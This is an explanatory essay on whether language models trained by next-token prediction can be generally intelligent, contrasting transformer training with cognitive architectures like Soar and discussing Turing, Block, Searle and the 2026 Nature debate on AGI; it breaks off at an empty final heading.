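# Next-token prediction, cognitive architecture and how close language models are to general intelligence

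## What do next-token prediction and cognitive architecture each describe?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text mainly by predicting how existing text continues. These models now hold conversations, write software and solve competition mathematics problems, but researchers disagree about whether this shows intelligence. Some think the models only simulate it, because they are trained to predict text and lack the organised parts of a mind, such as lasting memory, continuous learning and control over their own reasoning. Others think prediction has taught the models a partial form of general reasoning, and still others think only performance matters. These views affect how close researchers judge the models to be to general intelligence, which means competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. An artificial system with general intelligence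 at about human level is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ.

Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that such descriptions are rarely quite false but always leave readers with the wrong idea. Part of the problem is that people treat "it predicts the next token" and "it lacks a cognitive architecture" as the same claim, although they are about different things.

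### The prediction objective and the transformer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens, which don't have to mean anything on their own. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far.

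During training the correct next token is known, because the text already exists. The training program can therefore compute a penalty for each prediction, the loss:

loss = −log p(correct token | preceding tokens)

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is 4.61 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, 1.39 at 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5 and zero at certainty. The training objective is to minimise the average loss over the whole training text. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. The average cannot fall to zero, because no amount of knowledge determines the word after "My sister's name is". The best a model can do there is give each name a probability that matches how often it would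 really occur.

The loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct token, and not on how the network arrived at it. A table of word frequencies and a detailed model of a chess game would earn the same loss on a chess transcript if they happened to give the same probabilities. (They would not, on a long and unusual game, and much of the argument about language models turns on how often real text is like that.)

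The network is nearly always a transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which every position gathers information from earlier positions and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A final step converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Older networks read text word by word and had to compress everything so far into one fixed-size vector. A transformer can draw on any earlier position directly and process all positions in parallel during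 training, which made it practical to train on a large part of the internet.

To generate text, the software uses the probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The parameters stay as they were at the end of training.

### From base model to deployed system

Training a model to predict large amounts of text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues documents. Piper gave the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. She concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, so the invented facts prove little. The form of the reply is more informative, because the model treated the question as a fragment of a longer text, and a stronger base model may do the same.

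Developers then post-train the model in several steps. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests followed by good responses. Piper treats this as the point where the model stops being simply a next-token predictor. In terms of the training objective, that is too early, because instruction tuning normally keeps the same loss and changes only the text it is applied to.

Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes a complete answer, and the answer receives a score. The score may come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to imitate human raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p over a fixed text, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of r(x, y), where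 x is the task, y is the model's answer, and r is the score. No document supplies a correct next token during reinforcement learning, so training may favour an answer that nobody has written.

The leading chat systems have therefore not been "only trained to predict the next token" since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though they still output one token at a time. A reader commenting on Piper's column argued that models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. Piper had claimed nearly the reverse, that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages. The reader is right about the output format, but "predictor" fits badly after reinforcement learning, because the model's probabilities no longer estimate how any existing body of text continues. They are closer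 to a rule for choosing actions. How much of the ability comes from each stage has to be measured, and neither Piper nor the reader offers measurements.

Current systems have two further additions that a bare next-token predictor lacks. One is the chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can use to reach it. Keller and Eisenmann describe how developers fine-tune "reasoning" models to produce this text, and report gains on tasks that involve logic and relations. Each extra token means another pass through the network before the model answers.

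The other is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens it, inserts the contents into the text and runs the model again. Piper was using Claude, Anthropic's model, with a harness to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she mentioned that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop, and the system found the screenshot, read the message and fixed the code. The network itself only emitted tokens. Questions about what "the AI" can do, or what parts it has, are therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the term includes the harness.

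### What a cognitive architecture is

The term "cognitive architecture" comes from an older research programme. Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that psychology had many small theories of single phenomena and should now try for one set of mechanisms that accounts for all of them. A cognitive architecture is such a set, made up of the fixed parts of a mind (its memories, learning and control) and the way they work together. The term also covers a program that implements the theory. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) stresses that the architecture stays the same from task to task while the knowledge in it varies, and that it is not a method for solving any particular problem.

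Newell's candidate was Soar, which he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began to develop in the early 1980s. Soar has a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories: procedural (rules for what to do), semantic (facts) and episodic (snapshots of past situations). It acts by choosing operators, which are steps such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking up a fact.

Laird sketches a few rules for a task with toy blocks, and a small example shows how they interact. Suppose a robot must build a tower at a marked spot, with block A at the bottom, B on A and C on B. A and B are already in place, but C is elsewhere on the table with D on top of it. One decision cycle then runs as follows.

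1. Input. The positions of the four blocks enter working memory from the camera.
2. Elaboration. All rules that match the situation fire in parallel. One rule notes that A and B already belong to the tower. Another proposes, for every uncovered block that rests on a second block, an operator that moves it to the table; it fires once for B and once for D. A third rule rejects any operator that would move a block out of the tower, and so rules out the move of B.
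3. Selection. A fixed decision procedure compares the remaining preferences and selects the only candidate left, moving D.
4. Application. A rule that matches the selected operator writes a command for the arm.
5. Output. The command goes to the motor system, the arm moves D, and the next cycle begins with C uncovered.

Longer problems take more cycles. In the water jug puzzle, where the solver must measure out a given quantity with unmarked jugs, the best solution in *NL2GenSym* (2025) takes five cycles.

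Soar is more distinctive in how it handles a lack of knowledge. Without the rejecting rule, moving B and moving D would both remain options, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. Soar treats this as an impasse. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) gives three possible causes of an impasse: no operator is proposed, several are proposed and the agent cannot choose among them, or the agent has selected one and does not know how to carry it out. In each case Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the same cycle runs to resolve the impasse. Here the agent could imagine both moves, find that moving B undoes part of the tower, and return a preference for moving D. A learning mechanism called chunking then traces which facts about the original situation the conclusion depended on, and stores a lasting rule with those facts as its conditions. The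 agent therefore learns from a single episode while still working on the task, and the next time a similar choice comes up, the rule fires at once and prevents an impasse.

The psychologist John Anderson created ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, whose users care more about matching human data. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes its small working state, a set of buffers for the current goal, retrieved facts, perception and movement. One rule fires per cycle. Each stored fact has an activation level that depends partly on how recently and how often the system has used it. This level determines whether retrieval succeeds and how long it takes. Modellers can therefore compare ACT-R's response times and errors, as well as its answers, with people's.

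Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what Soar, ACT-R and a younger system named Sigma have in common in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017). The field now calls the result the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components:

- perception
- a motor system
- a working memory, through which the other parts communicate
- a procedural long-term memory, which selects actions
- a declarative long-term memory, which holds facts and experiences

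Procedural memory selects a single action on each cycle, based on the contents of working memory. In people, a cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds. Planning arises from many such cycles rather than from a module of its own. Both long-term memories learn gradually, as a by-product of use.

Some evidence suggests that the human brain is organised this way. Rosenbloom, in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, cites work by Stocco and colleagues in which the Common Model predicted the connections among the brain's functional circuits better than standard neuroscience models did. Rosenbloom co-authored the Common Model and is not a neutral judge of it. Even a perfect match would support the model only as an account of human cognition, and would not show that anything intelligent must have these five parts.

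Newell once defended a claim of that stronger kind. In 1976 he and Herbert Simon proposed that a system which manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Soar explicitly stores and manipulates symbols, whereas a transformer stores vectors and can be built without symbols. On a strict reading of the 1976 claim, language models must either fall short of general intelligence or have come to handle symbols in some form that their designers did not build in.

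### Four descriptions of one system

To compare the two traditions, Rosenbloom proposes dividing any theory of a whole mind into a fixed architecture and the variable content that fills it. In Newton's law of gravitation, the equation is the architecture, and the masses and the distance are the content. In Soar, the memories and the decision cycle are fixed and the rules vary. In a language model, the fixed part is the transformer, a fairly short list of equations, and the content is the parameter values that training produces. In his view, cognitive architectures have the richer fixed part, with learning during use and reflection on their own reasoning, while language models have far more content.

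The arguments about prediction run together four things that this comparison helps to keep apart.

| | Current language model | Soar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Prediction loss, then reward in reinforcement learning | None for the agent as a whole; reward can tune some rules that rank operators |
| Output format | One token at a time | One selected operator at a time |
| Network design (in Soar, the fixed program) | Transformer layers | Memories, decision procedure, learning mechanisms |
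| Learned algorithm | The computation that the trained parameters carry out | Rules acquired by chunking, alongside those that a programmer wrote |

We can infer little about how a system works from its output format. Soar also selects one operator at a time, and people speak one word at a time, yet nobody concludes from this that either does no planning. The network design matters more because it limits which information can reach each part of the computation and determines whether use causes any lasting change.

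People most often confuse the objective with the learned algorithm. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference with a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. By Alexander's account, which he admits is rough, the network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating such curves. "Predicting the next token" accurately describes the task but doesn't explain how the network does it. The study is not evidence of general reasoning, since counting characters is a modest ability.

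Alexander also draws a comparison with evolution, as do Keller and Eisenmann. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet the brains it produced can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. The comparison shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple mechanism. It cannot show that training on text has produced a sophisticated mechanism in any given model, because evolution also produced animals with much simpler nervous systems, such as jellyfish.

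### Marr's levels

Cognitive science has standard terms for sorting out this kind of confusion. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr used the example of a cash register, which adds prices because addition is the right way to combine them into a bill. It may use decimal or binary digits, with some rule for carrying, and knowing that it adds isn't enough to tell which digits it uses. Its physical parts may be gears or transistors.

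Next-token prediction belongs to the computational level, because it specifies a problem but not a procedure for solving it. A cognitive architecture belongs mostly to the algorithmic level, since it specifies kinds of memory, forms of representation and a cycle of processing. Laird says explicitly that Soar is based on the assumption that there are regularities above the level of neurons, and that it isn't tied to particular hardware. The corresponding description of a language model would explain the algorithm it has learned, but only fragments of that explanation exist. Keller and Eisenmann point out that this is odd, because engineers know the hardware, the equations and the objective exactly, yet still cannot derive from them what a trained model will be able to do.

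A system trained by next-token prediction may or may not have something like working memory and step-by-step control inside it, so the two phrases are not direct rivals. They fit Marr's levels imperfectly. The training loss defines the problem in pretraining, but after reinforcement learning a deployed model is solving a somewhat different one. The levels also aren't independent in practice, because an objective makes some procedures more likely than others and a network design makes some impossible.

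To make a serious case, a sceptic who argues from the training objective has to show that shallow statistical methods are enough to reach a low loss on real text, and that training settled on them. A sceptic who argues from architecture has to show that general intelligence needs the parts on the list, and that a trained transformer lacks them, has not learned substitutes, and cannot get substitutes from its harness.

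## Can behaviour alone show that a system is intelligent?

People judge one another's intelligence by what others say and do, without examining their brains. If the same method is good enough for machines, then a language model that performs well enough is intelligent, whatever its training objective was and whatever parts it lacks. Sceptics of this argument have to explain why the method works for people but not for language models.

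### Turing's criterion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions them in writing and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later versions ask a judge to tell a machine from a person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

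Turing did not treat success in the imitation game as necessary for thought. He conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose, but said this wouldn't matter if some machine could win. The game does reward imitation for its own sake. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer is off by 100. He later remarked that a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

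Turing's best argument for relying on behaviour is that follow-up questions can distinguish understanding from memorised answers. An oral examiner uses them to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Prepared answers run out quickly under this kind of questioning. Turing thought that anyone who still denied that the machine could think would have no better grounds for believing that other people think, which we accept by a "polite convention".

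Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30%. Erika Johnson reports for the university that the judges took actual humans for human much less often than they did GPT-4.5. A machine can't be more human than people are, so the judges must have relied partly on poor cues. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA exposed the same weakness in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. A sentence containing "father", for example, might produce the question "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

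### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used ELIZA to argue that a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on how gullible the judges are. He removed the judges from Turing's criterion and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" lets the definition include intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

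To build the machine, a team of programmers first writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
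3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. The process continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we learn nothing about his own ability from the games. Block denies that his reasoning rules out intelligence in every programmed machine. A machine programmed with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce replies that nobody had thought of in advance, and the intelligence would be its own.

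The table would be impossibly large. With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of different texts of 100 tokens, which is roughly 75 English words, is:

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Most possible texts are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out, but too many meaningful ones would remain. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. Four such sentences in a row give 10^60 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The hundred sentences of an hour's conversation give 10^1500, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

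Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction. His lookup table involves no contradiction, even if it would be too large to fit in the universe, so behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

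A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this conclusion and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block had already considered one possible gap in that behaviour, since a table completed last year contains nothing about this year's news. He answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

The example leaves open whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in machines that people could build. Nobody can build the table, so a real machine that replies sensibly to a wide range of new remarks must work from something far smaller than a list of replies. A language model with a trillion (10^12) parameters can assign probabilities to the next token after any of those 10^470 texts. To do this well, it has to use regularities in language and in what people write about.

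Newell and Simon similarly wrote that the task of intelligence is to prevent search from growing exponentially. Block considers adding this to the definition of intelligence, so that sensible replies would count only if the machine produces them without such growth. He objects that this gives up pure behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect someone who uses behaviour only as evidence of intelligence.

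A machine that could actually be built might still rely on shallow regularities. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with simple tricks like ELIZA's. It might do as well as most people, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say the models merely recombine patterns from their training text, which would make them roughly this kind of machine. Behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of intelligence when neither a stored answer nor a familiar trick would work.

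Block doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information quite differently from us, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave a better-known thought experiment against a different claim, that running a program is enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but doesn't understand Chinese. A common reply is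 that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese.

Block's argument allows that a program could be intelligent, provided it processes information in a suitable way. Searle's conclusion covers every program, whatever its algorithm, so it applies equally to a language model that has learned general reasoning and one that has stored phrases. Searle was also asking whether a program understands what its symbols mean. One can agree that it doesn't and still expect programs to perform every cognitive task that people can, which is what most definitions of AGI require.

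### The 2026 exchange in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in February 2026, argues that current language models are already AGI. Chen, Belkin and their two co-authors, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at UC San Diego, use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They point out that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They argue that we instead infer intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, where no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates, and that we should judge machines the same way.

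Johnson says they sort this evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading models have reached the expert tier, and that demanding the superhuman tier would be unfair because so few people reach it.

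Block's table can't refute this argument by itself, because the argument is that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, not that it logically guarantees it. The argument does depend on the assumption that a given performance is equally good evidence whether it comes from a person or a machine.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked that assumption in a comment on Daily Nous, which he also posted under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He begins with the look-up table, but his better argument is about evidence. We infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is the best explanation of it, and that inference should use everything we know. When a person answers a hard question, we also know that they have a human brain and aren't consulting a phone. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough but wouldn't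 be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | has the ability) / P(pass | lacks the ability)

Treating the same test result as stronger evidence of ability in a person than in a machine need not be a bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test taker is as likely as not to have the ability, and that any test taker who has it is certain to pass. If an unaided person without the ability would pass one time in 1,000, a pass raises the odds that the person has it to 1,000 to 1. If a machine without the ability would pass half the time, because it may have met the questions and answers in training, a pass raises the odds only to 2 to 1. An unfamiliar problem, written after training ended, makes a pass by recall less likely, so passing is stronger evidence of ability.

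Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether very good results alone could persuade him that a system is intelligent, he said no. He wants evidence that the system works in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, but concedes that nobody knows how we do it. He also writes that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

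In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, agrees that behaviour and mechanism should count together, but worries that no evidence could persuade some sceptics. He asks them to name in advance a test that someone could run, that would count equally for a human or an animal, and that would change their minds. He cites an experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching a demonstrator. When the demonstrator was gone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the farther one they had seen it move. He says sceptics responded even to results like this by insisting that insects only follow simple rules. He accepts that an objection based on mechanism can be valid in a particular case, but objects to applying it to every case regardless of the results.

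Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers build language models to produce text that resembles a thinking person's, so he considers it circular to use that resemblance as a test of thought. (He calls the view he attacks functionalism, but behaviourism would be more accurate, since functionalists define mental states partly by what causes what inside a system.) His objection is a good reason to distrust a conversational imitation test, but it has less force where the result can be checked without judging how human it looks. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

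Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the Nature article in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. Marcus also published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the original idea of AGI required flexibility and reliability in new situations, while benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers can train for them. They also argue that different processes can produce the same outputs. For example, pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do the same with new photographs, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly outside that task.

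Their most concrete evidence comes from comparing how people and language models rated the reliability of the same news outlets. The final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when they were told in the input that the evidence was uncertain.

The three conclude that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the underlying process supports general intelligence. Their own example suggests otherwise, because researchers found the difference in process by looking at behaviour in cases where the evidence was poor. The example supports using harder and more varied tests. The three also list weaknesses in performance, such as long-horizon reasoning, but newer models could improve on these without affecting the argument about process.

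### Does the known mechanism already explain the behaviour?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, gives another reason for treating people and machines differently. He says that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Language models, however, are artefacts that work by a known principle, the "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to add intelligence. He allows that AGI may be possible, but says that proof would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

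However, the principle he names is a training objective, not the learned algorithm that produces the behaviour. We can't infer from it whether a network multiplies two numbers by carrying digits or by recalling similar sums, so we can't use it to predict which multiplications the network will get wrong. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors in Nature, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing expected something like this, and wanted his game to admit machines whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked because the builders had used largely experimental methods.

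We can explain the replies of Block's table because we know its procedure and can trace each reply to a programmer who chose it. Vannacci's argument succeeds against that machine because its algorithm leaves it no reasoning to do. To make the same case against a language model, he would need to show that its learned algorithm consists of recall and shallow recombination. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have begun to test such claims directly.

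Vannacci might answer that engineers know every parameter as well as the objective, and can calculate any output exactly from the parameters. But this is true of any program on a digital computer. If that calculation counts as the known mechanism, the mechanism would explain anything a machine did, and no machine could meet his condition for recognising AGI.

The same problem would arise for human intelligence if neuroscience were complete. An account of every neuron in a mathematician's brain would explain each word of a proof without mentioning intelligence. We wouldn't conclude that the mathematician hadn't reasoned, because "reasoning" would describe, at a higher one of Marr's levels, what those neurons were doing. Similarly, it can be true that a language model computed a likely next token and that it did so by carrying out an addition.

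Appealing to the human origin of the concept doesn't remove this difficulty. That origin may guarantee that people count as intelligent, however their brains work. Block asks what he would say if humans turned out to process information like his table, and admits that he isn't sure. But even a guarantee for people wouldn't settle whether machines are intelligent, because they may not share whatever makes people intelligent.

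### Intelligence as process

A proposal from August 2026 tries to say which features of a process matter. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising. A finished proof or painting is only a trace of this activity. Language models learn mostly from such traces, since people rarely record their false starts. The proposal lists seven features of the process:

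- making many attempts and revising them
- returning to the work over time and building on earlier attempts
- tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too early
- changing course when the material resists, as when a proof fails
- judging which problems are worth solving
- answering other people's objections
- changing through the work, so that one approaches the next problem differently

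Richardson and colleagues use these features to define an intermediate standard for comparing systems. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they share the seven features, even if they realise them differently. "Hard" equivalence would require the same algorithm and the same basic operations, which is too strict a standard for comparing a computer with a brain.

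Centaur shows why weak equivalence may not be enough. This language model was trained further on more than ten million human choices in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's behaviour on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. But when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, it often still matched people's usual choices, which suggests that it wasn't using the meaning of the instructions.

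Richardson and colleagues then rate nine kinds of AI agent. All of them generate and revise attempts, at least on hard tasks, and most of the agents with tools respond to feedback from their environment. None chooses its own problem. The memory ratings are more debatable. Richardson and colleagues say that an agent that reads back its own notes only "displays" continuity over time, because the solver itself hasn't carried the work forward. By this standard, a person with severe amnesia who relied on a notebook would fail too. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared the limits of language models to such neurological deficits and doubted that these limits rule out general intelligence.

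The proposed "process audits" would measure the features by scoring people and machines on how they work as well as on their answers. One audit task has no single correct answer but is phrased as if it had one, and the scorer checks whether the solver notices. Another gives the solver the same problem in a later session, with the record of the earlier session removed. These would be useful tests, but Block's argument still applies because they observe only behaviour. An even larger table that contained every false start, revision and admission of doubt would pass. The definition excludes such a table, since looking up a stored answer isn't working one out, but no audit could detect the table without examining the system's internal workings.

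It is also unclear why all seven features should be necessary. A solver who reaches a worse answer through a fuller process can score higher than one who gets it right at once. That is reasonable for studying how people develop expertise, but using it as a standard of general intelligence would need further argument, because we don't usually think less of a mathematician for seeing a solution immediately.

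### Three positions on process

One position is that the process behind a system's behaviour is irrelevant to whether the system is intelligent. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote that a robot which behaved like a speaker in all essential ways would deserve the same credit for knowing a language as a human, however different its mechanisms were. Anyone who holds this view has to call Block's table intelligent or find some fault in its behaviour. On this view, discoveries about how a language model works internally might help engineers improve it, but they couldn't change whether it counts as AGI.

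A second position treats the process behind a system's behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Gilestro holds it, and Maudlin's comparison with fruit supports it. Chen and colleagues also fit here because they infer intelligence from behaviour, although they think the behavioural evidence is already sufficient. On this view, learning that a model passed a test by recall would lower both the credit it deserves for passing and our expectations for unfamiliar tasks, while learning that it used a general method would raise both.

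The remaining position is that the process behind a system's behaviour is part of what intelligence is. A system that never gave a wrong answer could then still fail to be intelligent because of how it works. Block defends a modest version that excludes certain processes, such as looking up complete replies. Richardson and colleagues defend a more demanding version that requires particular features.

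The evidential and constitutive positions differ only on systems that behave alike in every possible circumstance, which no finite set of tests can establish. In practice, different mechanisms will usually produce different behaviour in some circumstances, and researchers can find the difference if they know where to look. They can therefore use evidence about mechanism to predict which tasks language models will manage next, without deciding whether process is part of the definition of intelligence.

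## Does training a model to predict text limit what it can learn?

Many sceptics infer a language model's limits from its training objective. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a language model only for matching text.
2. Matching text takes only statistics of form, that is, facts about which words tend to occur with which others.
3. A model learns nothing beyond what its training objective requires.

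Sceptics argue that a language model has learned only statistical patterns in the form of text, however thoughtful its output looks. Their argument fails without a premise they usually leave unstated, that a model learns no more than it needs to predict text.

The argument has to be about what training teaches, since producing one token at a time rules nothing out. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain this with the chain rule of probability:

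P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any pattern of writing, including a good mathematician's, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a predictor.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a model trained only on text can learn form but not meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Training text contains the expressions but not what speakers used them to communicate.

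They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A "hyper-intelligent" octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

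When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give usable advice, because people have written a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument is decisive only if memorising pairs is the only way to predict replies without grasping meaning. Nobody could build such a store of pairs, which would be Block's look-up table, and the octopus story leaves open what a good predictor would use instead.

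In the story, the octopus also has full powers of reasoning from the start and lacks only the link between words and things. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows that a text predictor doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, not that it can't reason.

In a second thought experiment, which is easier to assess, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller say that it could not work out what a new program would output, because the code alone doesn't contain that information. They consider the objection that real code includes unit tests, which state the result a function should give for a particular input, and reply that the model's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret such tests. This reply is weak, because a model that can work out the number in a test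 will predict that token better, and so have a lower loss, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the social and environmental harms of large models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase "stochastic parrot" only labels the conclusion, so anyone who doubts that conclusion still needs the argument from form.

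### Simple objectives and complex systems

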